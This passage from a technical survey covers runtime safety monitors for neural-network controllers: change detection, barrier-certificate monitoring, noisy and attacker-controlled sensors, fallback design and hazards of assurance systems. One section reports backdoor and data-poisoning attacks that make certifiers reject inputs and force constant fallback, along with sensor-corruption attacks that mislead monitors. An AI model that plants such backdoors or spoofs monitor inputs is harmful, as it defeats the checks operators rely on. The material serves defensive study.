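Restarting works, but the delay is still long. The simulated delay of 34.5 readings is about three times the theoretical limit, log T / D, which is 10.6 readings for D = 0.72 and T = 2,000. At ten readings a second and 20 m/s, the simulated delay corresponds to 69 m. The paper's formula gives high readings a high p-value, on which h loses, so the reported delays make sense only with the ranking reversed, as it is here.

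The result after 250 readings is poor because, when a car enters fog 25 s into a drive, only its first 250 readings differ from those of a drive spent wholly in fog. Waiting longer adds foggy readings but no clear ones. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, for any fixed T, no detector that limits false alarms to α for every distribution can guarantee a chance greater than α of detecting each possible change.

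Computing time is another obstacle. The published algorithm for the optimal version updates about t²/2 products at reading t. After an hour at ten readings a second, this is about 650 million updates per reading, so an onboard version would have to drop most of the old bets.

For a moving car, the main difficulty is again the assumption of independence. Cai and Koutsoukos measured a delay of under 1 s for their heuristic detectors in simulated emergency braking. A car at 20 m/s travels less than 20 m in that time, which is much better than 55 m, but the result comes without a guarantee and they measured it only for heavier rain.

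### Testing a barrier certificate during operation

Betting can also test a safety certificate directly, without needing exchangeable data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a monitor for systems with random disturbances. For these systems, the barrier function B takes a different form from the one described earlier. B is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. The chance of ever leaving the safe set is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state.

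If B is a network trained on samples, or conditions have changed since training, the expected value may rise after all. The monitor accumulates evidence of this in a number M, which starts at 1:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ · (1 + λₜ(B(xₜ₊₁) − B(xₜ))).

The bet λₜ may depend only on past readings and must lie between 0 and 1/B(xₜ), which keeps M from becoming negative. For example, if λₜ = 5 and B rises from 0.20 to 0.22, M grows by 10%. As long as the certificate is valid, the expected value of M never rises. Ville's inequality also holds for such processes, so if the alarm is raised when M reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm at any time during a run is at most α. This bound holds even when readings are correlated, because the condition on B applies to the next step given everything that came before. The monitor needs no calibration data or model of the motion.

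The largest permitted bet, λₜ = 1/B(xₜ), makes M equal to B(xₜ)/B(x₀). With α = 5%, B must rise to 20 times its starting value before the detector notices a change, and a run that starts at B = 0.2 may leave the safe set long before that. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the bet to recent changes in B and stop betting while B is falling, to keep the evidence collected so far.

The adaptive monitor was tested in 1,000 simulated runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With α = 5% and a constant threshold, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state for one valid certificate, and zero for another. For a certificate that was invalid from the outset, the evidence took about 300 steps (30 s in that system) to reach the threshold. Stopping each run at the alarm lowered the share of runs that left the safe set from 43% to 23%. An alarm is evidence that the certificate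 is invalid, but it doesn't mean the system will leave the safe set. In another system, a disturbance invalidated the certificate and 47% of runs raised an alarm, although none left the safe set.

The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm under the control of π₀.₅, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotated motion commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. An alarm locked the arm's brakes. With α = 10%, they compared three thresholds over 180 faulty runs:

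| Threshold for M | Guaranteed limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The best result therefore comes with a weaker guarantee than you would expect from α. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but 30 runs are only enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%. The barrier function also reads 134 exact coordinates from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

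In some of the runs that the monitor failed to stop, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or under 2 s, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. When the alarm came before the exit, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 s, earlier. That is more than enough time for an arm that stops almost at once, but too little for a car at 20 m/s, which needs 4 s to stop.

### Gradual drift and single dangerous frames

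The delays so far are for sudden changes. If fog thickens slowly, so that the mean score rises from 0 to 1 over 10 s, the CUSUM statistic tends to fall until the mean passes 0.5, and the alarm comes roughly 10 s after the fog begins. This delay may matter little if the network copes with light fog, but if it fails at the first haze, the vehicle would travel about 200 m without an alarm. A conformal martingale has a further problem with slow changes, because the drifting scores join the comparison set and make later scores look less unusual.

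CUSUM can miss a single dangerous frame. If a reflection raises the score to 6 for one frame, the CUSUM rises by 5.5, well short of the alarm threshold of 13.8, and typically returns to zero about 11 frames later. This prevents false alarms from isolated outliers, but it also means that the network acts on the bad frame. A separate threshold for single frames would catch it. If the engineers allow each test one false alarm per two million frames, the single-frame threshold rises from 4.75 to 4.89 and the CUSUM delay grows by only 1.4 steps.

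Even this combination misses a dangerous frame that looks ordinary, such as the reading at 51 m and 22 m/s. Preventing that collision requires a check that decides on the current reading, such as the membership test or the Simplex monitor, because waiting for a second reading takes too long. Those checks cannot detect a lasting change such as an icy road, which accumulated evidence can reveal.

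## Deciding membership from noisy or corrupted sensors

The membership test and the Simplex monitor both use the current reading, and so far we have assumed that the car measures gap and speed exactly, but real sensors have errors. The certificate for box A still holds for a wrong reading, because it covers the numbers that the network receives. But the recoverable set and the trigger set (the states in which the monitor leaves the network in charge) consist of true physical states, as do the regions in most proofs about a network and a vehicle together. The monitor has to decide from measurements alone whether the true state lies in such a region.

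### Testing every state that fits the reading

Let W be a region of true states for which a proof holds, and let B(x̂) be the set of true states that could have produced the reading x̂. The sound test accepts x̂ only if every state in B(x̂) lies in W. Engineers can do most of this work in advance by shrinking W to

W′ = {x̂ : B(x̂) ⊆ W}.

The monitor then only has to look up the reading in W′.

Suppose the car's sensors can be wrong by up to 3 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the speed. At a measured 20 m/s the true speed may be 21 m/s, from which the fallback needs 21²/10 = 44.1 m to stop. The true gap may be 3 m shorter than the measured one, so the measured gap must be at least 47.1 m instead of 40 m. The other switching conditions shift by similar amounts:

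| Condition, at a measured speed of 20 m/s | Gap needed, exact sensors | Measured gap needed, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback can stop the car now | 40 m | 47.1 m |
| It still can after one period in which the network does not speed up | 42 m | 49.2 m |
| It still can after one period of any network output | 42.8 m | 50.1 m |

Box A begins at 45 m, so for readings between 45 and 49.2 m at 20 m/s, the certificate no longer ensures that the fallback can stop the car afterwards.

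If the three boxes were a region of true states, each would shrink by 3 m at both ends of its gap range and by 1 m/s at both ends of its speed range, except at standstill. About 60% of the total area would remain. Shrinking each box separately is stricter than necessary where two boxes meet. For a reading of 45 m and 12 m/s, some of the possible true states lie in box A and the rest in box B, so the proofs cover all of them. Shrinking the union of the boxes instead leaves 65%.

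For the car, the worst consistent state is always the one with the shortest gap and the highest speed, so the monitor needs to check only that state. For other systems, the worst state may lie anywhere in B(x̂). *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) points out that a controller must then satisfy infinitely many constraints to be safe for every consistent state.

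### When no action suits every consistent state

The fallback also has to work from measurements. This makes no difference to the car, because full braking is the right action in every consistent state. But in some systems different states need opposite actions. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, give the example of a system that drifts away from zero,

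ẋ = x + u,

and has to stay between −1 and 1. At the right edge the controller must choose u ≤ −1, and at the left edge u ≥ 1. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be as large as 1, no choice of u is safe for both edges. With exact measurements, the controller could keep the system inside the limits from any starting point between them.

In a second example, Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a controller that picks an action that is safe for all consistent states whenever one exists. From several starting points, it still steered the system into a region where no such action existed. They therefore construct a smaller set in which a safe action always exists, and keep the system inside it. So far, the method covers systems with a single control input and assumes that this input can be arbitrarily large, which is not true of real actuators.

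Engineers therefore cannot always account for noisy measurements by shrinking a recoverable set computed for exact ones. The shrunken set correctly identifies recoverable states, but the fallback may be unable to determine which action recovers them. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds a similar limit for controllers with a built-in robustness term. The guarantee for the original safe set holds if errors are small, but larger errors leave a guarantee only for an inflated set that includes some unsafe states.

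### Where error bounds come from

A data sheet may state a sensor's largest error, but some state variables have no sensor. An interval observer uses a model of the motion to compute a lower and an upper bound for each variable while the system runs. In the simplest version, the program moves the old bounds forward in time and intersects them with the range allowed by the new reading. Suppose the car drives at a steady speed between 17 and 19 m/s, and the gap is between 57 and 63 m. After 0.1 s, the gap must be between 55.1 and 61.3 m. A new reading of 56 m, with an error of at most 3 m, puts it between 53 and 59 m. The gap is therefore between 55.1 and 59 m, a range 3.9 m wide, compared with 6 m from the sensor alone. If the two ranges did not overlap, the model or one of the error bounds would have to be wrong.

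In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed an interval observer for systems that contain a neural network and tested it on a simulated steering system. They bound the network's output by treating positive and negative weights separately. For the upper bound, they multiply positive weights by the inputs' upper bounds and negative weights by the inputs' lower bounds. For example, if the weights are 2 and −3 and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is between −3 and 2.

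The resulting bounds hold if the model is right and engineers know limits for the initial state and the external inputs. Wang and colleagues warn that the bounds can still drift too far apart to be useful, so the design adds a condition that limits the distance between them. The model also treats the measurements as incomplete but exact, so noisy sensors would require an additional allowance.

Once engineers have an error bound, they can use it in a proof before deployment. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the error can take any value within the bound at any moment. They then compute all the states from which some sequence of such errors would cause a failure. One of their examples is a lunar rover whose position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis while it drives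 in the dark, and returns to zero when it turns on its headlights. The computation gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without lights from each state, and the rover turns them on before then. In the same study, 10,000 random runs from each state missed many of the unsafe states, presumably because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

Their other example shows why a learned perception system seldom has a true error bound. A network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images. Nobody can prove how wrong it could be over all possible images, because no formula gives the correct answer for an image. Lin and colleagues instead used bounds containing a chosen share of the errors on simulated test images. They could verify that the aircraft stays on the runway for bounds containing up to 99.68% of these errors. At 99.7%, the original controller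 failed verification, although controllers with other settings passed. The 99.68% bounds leave out 0.32% of errors, which at ten images a second would mean an error outside the bounds about every 31 s on average. Such an error need not cause an accident, but the proof assumes that it never happens.

In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) model the error with a probability distribution instead of a fixed bound. They argue that uncertainty changes as the system moves, so a fixed margin large enough for the worst moments is larger than necessary at all others. Their unsafe set depends on both the estimate and its current uncertainty. In simulations, it nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a monitor treated the estimate as exact. The method guarantees that the true state is outside the failure set with probability at least 1 − δ at each instant, but it does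 not limit the probability of a failure over a whole drive. The guarantee also requires the estimator's uncertainty to be correct. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) notes that if the noise is unbounded, no method can guarantee safety for all time, and engineers can only limit the probability of failure over a finite period.

### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

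Without an error bound, a monitor can still estimate how likely it is that the assumptions of a proof hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, do this in three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions. These usually concern the initial state, the equations of motion and the relation between the measurements and the true state.
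2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded runs.
3. Combine the confidences into one.

A monitor is well calibrated if an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which its confidence is 0.8. The calibration error is the average difference between the confidence and the actual frequency. To reduce it, the researchers replace each raw output m by

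m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

with c and d fitted to the recorded runs.

If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the combined confidence is the product M₁M₂. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 this is 0.72. The rule is exact if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are perfectly calibrated. For imperfect monitors whose calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂ at every confidence level, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the product's average calibration error is at most

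max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂).

If both errors are 0.05 and both confidences vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit is 0.19.

The proof needs three conditions. First, the two assumptions must be independent among cases with the same combined confidence. Second, the combined confidence must provide no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor provides. Third, knowing the combined confidence must not increase the variance of either monitor's output. The researchers say that the first condition held approximately in their experiments and the third always held.

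They also describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the violations share a cause, but it seems to be conservative when the violations do share one. Suppose each of two assumptions holds 90% of the time, so that independence predicts both hold 81% of the time. If fog always breaks both together, both hold 90% of the time and the prediction is too cautious. If they never fail at the same time, both hold only 80% of the time and the prediction is slightly too confident.

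The combined confidence estimates whether the assumptions hold, but engineers want to know whether the system will be safe. The end-to-end result limits the calibration error for safety to a + b + c, where a is the largest chance of safety for a run that the model does not account for, b is the largest chance of safety for a run that the model covers but that violates the assumptions, and c is the combined confidence's calibration error for the assumptions. The limit is useful only if violations usually lead to failure. At 35 m and 17 m/s, the car is outside every verified box, yet its network brakes well. If most unproved states were like this one, b would be close to 1 and the limit would be meaningless.

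Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. The first is a weak car that must swing back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor errors were in the verified range, and the other tests whether the last six observations fit the model for the less steep of two hills. The second system is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline for the next 30 s. Its monitors check the current position and heading, and whether the vehicle still behaves as the model predicts, which a stuck fin can prevent.

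| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Calibration error for safety, state monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| The same, model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| The same, product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| The same, logistic regression on both outputs | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| AUROC for predicting safety, better single monitor | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| AUROC for predicting safety, product | 0.784 | 0.821 |
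| Largest overstatement of the chance of safety, product | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The product roughly halved the calibration error for the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, the difference between 0.107 and 0.111 is far smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so the product was no better calibrated than the state monitor alone. The comparison also favours the product somewhat, because each single monitor tracks only one of the two assumptions that safety depends on. Logistic regression was at least as well calibrated as the product, but fitting it requires recordings of both monitors' outputs from the same runs.

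The last row, which matters most for a safety check, shows that in the worst range of confidence levels, the system was safe about 18 percentage points less often than the monitor predicted. A calibration that penalises overconfidence removed this overstatement for the underwater vehicle but raised the average calibration error to 0.31. For the mountain car it made almost no difference, because the model monitor became less conservative when its confidence was above 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning instead of relying on it for the final decision about safety.

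### Sensors under an attacker's control

An error bound or a calibrated confidence doesn't help if an attacker can make a sensor report any value. Suppose the car has two gap sensors, one reading 60 m and the other 30 m, and the attacker controls one of them. The monitor can't tell which reading is false. With three sensors, the two uncompromised ones agree, so the monitor can take the majority reading. It doesn't need separate speed sensors here because it can compute speed from successive gaps.

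Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, generalises this to systems with a linear model. The application is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells and many measurements come from handsets that an attacker may own. The attacker can write any values to a fixed set of q measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor interrupts the controller only once the state has left the trigger set. The paper proves that, without measurement noise, this monitor keeps the system safe against every such attack if and only if, whichever 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine the part of the state that safety depends on.

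For the car, q = 1, so at least one gap sensor must remain after removing any two, which means the car needs at least three.

If the condition holds, the monitor can tell whether the state is safe, and the usual Simplex argument applies. If the condition fails, some unsafe state differs from a safe one on at most 2q channels. If the system is in the unsafe state, an attacker can make half of these channels report what the safe state would produce. The readings would be the same if the system were in the safe state and the attacker made the other half report what the unsafe state would produce. Each case requires at most q corrupted channels, so the monitor cannot tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Because it must not interrupt in the safe case, it cannot interrupt in the unsafe case either.

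This direction of the proof assumes that the learned controller can drive the system into the hidden unsafe state. In a six-cell model, the controller could not do this when it controlled only one or two cells. Such a system may be safe without meeting the condition.

The attack still works when the sensors are noisy, because adding the same noise to two identical sets of readings does not make them distinguishable. But the guarantee fails if the noise has no upper limit, because no finite number of readings then identifies the state with certainty.

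A set-valued monitor keeps every state that is consistent with the readings and at most q corrupted channels, and hands over to the fallback if any of them lies outside the trigger set. It stays safe even when the 2q condition fails, as long as the true state is among those it keeps. With two gap sensors reading 60 and 30 m at 20 m/s, it would brake. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels of a network that could tolerate only one corrupted channel. Cells overload when their load deviates from the target by 1 or more:

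| Monitor | Largest deviation | Step at which the fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on one consistent state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Switches as soon as consistent states disagree about safety | 0.228 | 5 |
| Set-valued | 0.580 | 13 |
| Set-valued, without carrying old estimates forward | 18.5 | 18 |
| Ordinary least-squares estimate from all channels | 0.770 | 14 |

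The set-valued monitor prevented the overload while keeping the learned controller active for eight steps longer than the monitor that switches at the first disagreement. It reconstructs the state from a window of past readings, so its estimates are several steps old and it has to project them forward to the current step. The least-squares monitor also prevented the overload, but only under this particular attack.

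The drawback is that the fallback may take over when nothing is wrong. The safe case produces the same readings as the attack, so any monitor that switches to the fallback during the attack would also switch in the safe case. An attacker can therefore force the fallback at will, which is harmful if the fallback is itself risky.

With a limit v̄ on the total noise in the window, the set-valued monitor remains safe, and Al-Eryani gives a condition for when it can leave the learned controller in charge:

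2v̄/γ ≤ τ − τ₀.

The learned controller should be free to act while the deviation is at most τ₀, but the monitor switches away from it if any state consistent with the sensor readings has a deviation above τ. The set of consistent states must therefore be no wider than τ − τ₀. Its width depends on the noise and on γ, which measures how strongly the safety-relevant output shows up in the channels that remain after the worst removal of 2q. With γ = 0.913, τ = 0.3 and τ₀ = 0.2, the noise may be at most 0.046. With more noise, the monitor will sometimes interrupt a system that is well inside its limits.

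Engineers can relax the requirement by defining safety narrowly. In the six-cell model, the monitor tolerates one corrupted channel if every cell must stay within its limit, two if only one particular cell matters, and three if only the total load matters. Measurements that an attacker cannot corrupt help more. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor still tolerates only one corrupted channel, but three counters determine the state on their own, so all six handset channels can be corrupt. For the car, one gap sensor that no attacker can reach would be enough, however many others are compromised.

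These numbers come from a small symmetric network and assume that the attacker never changes channels. They are also sensitive to errors in the model. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to 400 samples, a relative error of 0.14% raised the calculated tolerance from one channel to three, because the error made hidden states appear faintly visible. Ignoring visibility below a set threshold gave the correct answer of one.

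## When the fallback is unavailable or unsafe

The Simplex argument assumes that a working fallback is ready whenever the monitor raises an alarm. But the fault that triggers the alarm may also disable the fallback, and the fallback manoeuvre can itself cause an accident.

### Faults that affect both controllers

Once the car has begun to brake fully, it needs no further measurements. But the monitor uses the measured gap to decide when to start braking, so if a camera network overestimates the gap, the fallback may never start. Other fallbacks need measurements the whole time they run. The path-following robot of Jäger and colleagues, for example, uses its heading and its distance from the path to steer back, so a wrong position leads to errors in the fallback as well as the main controller.

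*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) finds the same dependence in a hypothetical flight test. A neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another, and an assurance program corrects any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test range. A separate monitor checks limits such as airspeed and roll. All three receive the same position reports, so one faulty sensor can give them all the wrong position. The remedy is a safety pilot on board, who can compare the instruments with the view from the window. An aircraft without a pilot would need another independent way to check its position.

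### Keeping a recovery set within reach

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* covers the case where the perception network fails completely. The method assumes that a few simple measurements, such as speed, stay accurate. A recovery set is a set of safe states in which a policy can keep the system indefinitely using only these measurements. Examples are the stationary states of a car and the landed states of a drone, which stays safe on the ground with its motors off even without a position estimate.

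MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The fallback-safe version works as follows:

1. Estimate the state with the perception network, whose error must stay within a stated bound in normal operation.
2. Compute two plans. One pursues the task. The other uses only the simple measurements and reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and whatever the estimation error within the bound.
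3. Make both plans start with the same action, and carry out that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, carry out the rest of the fallback plan from before the alarm.

The fallback plan is usable because both plans start with the same action. The program computed the fallback plan from the last good estimate, and the system has already carried out its first step. If no suitable pair of plans exists for a manoeuvre, the controller has to choose a different manoeuvre, which restricts normal operation. The error bound also affects this restriction, since a large bound forces cautious plans and a small one causes more alarms.

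In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road 2 m wide, with permitted landing areas on both sides. It slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had a plan to reach the far side without vision. Under a second controller, which computed its fallback plan only after vision failed, the drone came down on the road. In another simulation, vision failed during a landing. The drone with a fallback plan climbed away, while a drone without one crashed. Climbing is safe in the model, but the model does not include a battery, so a real drone would eventually need another recovery set.

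The drone simulations used a perfect monitor. The researchers tested a real one in a flight simulator, where a network steered a taxiing aircraft by camera and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. To calibrate the monitor, they recorded 100 runs and, for each run with a perception fault, took the novelty score at the moment the error first exceeded its bound. The calibration limits missed faults rather than false alarms, as in the flight-test monitor of Feldman and colleagues.

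In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed below the limit at every setting. With a limit of 5%, the monitor raised almost no alarms in runs without a perception fault. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left it. But 10% is high for an aircraft, and for a limit of 0.1% the engineers would need at least 1,000 recorded faults, because with fewer the monitor would raise an alarm at every step. The guarantee also assumes that the weather in operation follows the same distribution as in the calibration runs.

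The safety proof requires the alarm to come no later than the first estimate outside the error bound. A CUSUM test that takes 28 readings to detect fog does not meet this condition if the estimates fall outside the bound as soon as the fog begins. By the time of the alarm, the program would have based its latest fallback plan on bad estimates.

### A verified obstacle detector beside the network

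Another solution is to give the fallback its own, simpler perception. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, proposed this for obstacles that a car's network fails to detect. A classical algorithm looks for obstacles in laser-scanner data, and the car brakes to a stop if the network has missed one in its way. The detector does not classify obstacles, but it provably finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

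kx + b,

where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm.

This formula implies a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m. The detector then finds an obstacle 0.5 m high from 30 m away. If the scanner delivers two readings a second and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, which limits it to 15 m/s. For obstacles 0.8 m high, the detection distance is 60 m and the limit rises to about 22 m/s.

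The detector doesn't know where the lanes are, so the car also brakes for harmless obstacles beside its lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, reduce this unnecessary braking by exchanging information in both directions:

- The safety layer receives the network's lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for obstacles in the next lane and ignores those further away.
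- If the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the position of the obstacle, and the planner tries again. The car brakes only if the new action also fails the check.

The second link preserves the guarantee because the safety layer checks every action before the car carries it out, although the proof does not model replanning time. The first link needs more care because it lets an unverified output influence the verified layer. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the output is independent of the network's obstacle detection, meaning neither function feeds into the other. They prohibit using anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because a single upstream fault could then disable both the detector and its fallback.

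This definition does not exclude a common cause. Lane detection and obstacle detection can be independent in this sense and still fail together, for example when glare blinds the camera that both use. The proof covers only the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone leads to unsafe behaviour, f₂ the same for the obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probabilities of unsafe behaviour are:

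| System | Formula | With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 0.51 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but it is large with these invented values. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe regardless, but this is true of only some lane faults. A small error in a lane boundary might do no harm until it causes the system to assign an obstacle to the wrong lane.

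They tested the lane link in a driving simulator by replaying the network's commands from an empty road, so that it ignored a parked obstacle. Each figure comes from ten runs:

| | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

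The lane link made the system far more useful without causing a collision, but the tests assumed correct lane detection. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, neither safety system completed a route, because each run ended as soon as the car stopped. Nobody has yet tested the lane link together with the replanning link. The researchers tested the replanning link in another simulator with a different planner, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

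The guarantee assumes that no sensor fails, the car keeps to its speed limit, and obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, as on a motorway with separated traffic. It does not hold for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Forcing the system to use its fallback

Requiring a certificate for each input gives an attacker a new target. Even if the certifier is sound and never approves an unstable answer, an attacker can try to make it reject stable ones. If the attack succeeds, the system has to use its fallback all the time.

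Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, demonstrated this with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a chosen mark, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. Here the mark makes the network's answers so unstable that the certifier finds no proof. The attacker either supplies the finished network or slips some misleading examples into the training data. In these results, ε is the largest permitted change to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

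| Images and training method | Attacker's access | ε | Marked images certified, clean network | Marked images certified, network with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, training for certification | Controls the training | 0.05 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Digits, training against attacks | Adds 1% to the data | 0.02 | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Digits, training for certification | Adds 1% to the data | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
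| Digits, training for certification | Adds 1% to the data | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Traffic signs, training for certification | Adds to the data | 0.005 | 83.0% | 40.8% |

In the results, the drop of 95 percentage points appears only when the attacker controls the training, although the abstract attributes it to 1% of poisoned data. Poisoning 1% of the data caused a drop of at most 77 points in the main experiment and 85 in a separate one. On unmarked images, the certified share fell by at most 8 points, so an ordinary test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

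In the fourth row, the attack barely reduced the certified share. But across five values of ε, including this one, the attacked networks classified only 8.8% of the marked images correctly on average, no better than guessing among ten digits, so the certified answers were stable but mostly wrong.

In the third row, the share of marked images that go to the fallback rises from 2.8% to 66.2%. If a person reviews each rejected image and takes 1,000 times as long as the network, the average time per marked image rises from 29 to 663 times the network's time. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just occasional difficult cases.

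The researchers also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Removing inactive units from one network raised the certified share of marked images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for unmarked ones. The other two defences detected nothing, because they look for marks that push the network towards a particular wrong answer.

Most of these networks are small. For a larger traffic-sign network, the certifier approved only 20% of ordinary images at ε = 0.005 and none at ε = 0.01, so the system would have used its fallback most of the time even without an attack.

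This attack does not work on a Simplex monitor that tests only the state. But a network with a backdoor could still force the fallback by repeatedly driving the system to the edge of the trigger set.

### The cost of an unnecessary fallback

Even without an attacker, most alarms may be false. The novelty detector in the earlier example raised 950 real alarms and 49,950 false ones per million readings. Suppose a novel input leads to an accident with probability r if the network stays in charge, and each use of the fallback causes an accident with probability q. The check prevents at most 950r accidents and causes 50,900q, so it improves safety only if q is less than about 0.019r. If half of the novel inputs would lead to an accident, the fallback must cause accidents in fewer than about 1 in 107 uses for the check to improve safety.

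This condition might fail for the car in traffic. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first 3.4 s after the first starts braking, with a speed difference of 7.5 m/s. The proof about the fallback remains correct because it concerns only the gap in front.

A gentler intervention reduces this danger. In their flight test, Hobbs and colleagues want to use a filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one instead of switching to a fixed manoeuvre. For the car, h is again d − v²/10, the distance to spare. If the filter allows h to shrink by at most its current value per second, h never reaches zero, and the permitted accelerations are

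u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s, this allows +2 m/s² at a gap of 68 m, 0 at 60 m, −2.5 at 50 m and −5 at 40 m, so braking builds up gradually. The drawback is that the filter starts to restrict the network at 68 m, whereas the Simplex switch does not intervene until 42.8 m.

The rule for returning control also affects how serious a false alarm is. Fallback-safe MPC never returns control, so a single false alarm ends the mission.

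### Hazards of the assurance system itself

Hobbs and colleagues examined their flight test with a method called systems theoretic process analysis. For every command that one part of the system sends to another, the analysts ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early, too late or of the wrong duration. They applied this to the assurance program as well as the network, and found that the program could itself endanger the aircraft:

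| Hazard | Possible cause | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The program commands an unsafe manoeuvre | The operator enters a wrong separation distance, or two components use different units of speed | Plausibility checks and a common format |
| The manoeuvre takes the aircraft into the other aircraft's jet wash | The program has no model of jet wash | The safety pilot watches for it |
| The command comes too late | The calculation overruns the control period, or clocks drift apart | A time limit and a shared clock |
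| The program finds no safe command | Someone switches it on when the aircraft is already too close | A warning before activation, and an alert to the pilot |

An avoidance manoeuvre can also be too violent for the airframe or the pilot. If it exceeds the limits of the separate flight monitor, that monitor switches off both the network and the assurance program and hands control to the pilot, even in the middle of an emergency. The researchers require the assurance program to stay within the monitor's limits, but leave open how much margin this needs.

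Many of the safeguards depend on the safety pilot, and the analysis lists ways the pilot could fail, such as distraction, overload or loss of consciousness under high acceleration. It gives no probabilities for these hazards, and the designers still have to set the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses.

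## Robots and agents built on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad collections of text or images and then adapt to many tasks. Some now steer robots, turning a camera image and an instruction such as "go to the red circle" into a movement. Others act as software agents, which read text and issue commands to other programs. The region checks described so far require a network small enough for a proof program to handle and a formula for the set V, and foundation models usually meet neither requirement.

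### What a verified region could contain

Verified neighbourhoods leave most real images uncovered, and text is even harder to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 pieces. Grouping similar texts into neighbourhoods is of little use, because inserting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Nobody has a formula that identifies the texts to which an agent will respond safely.

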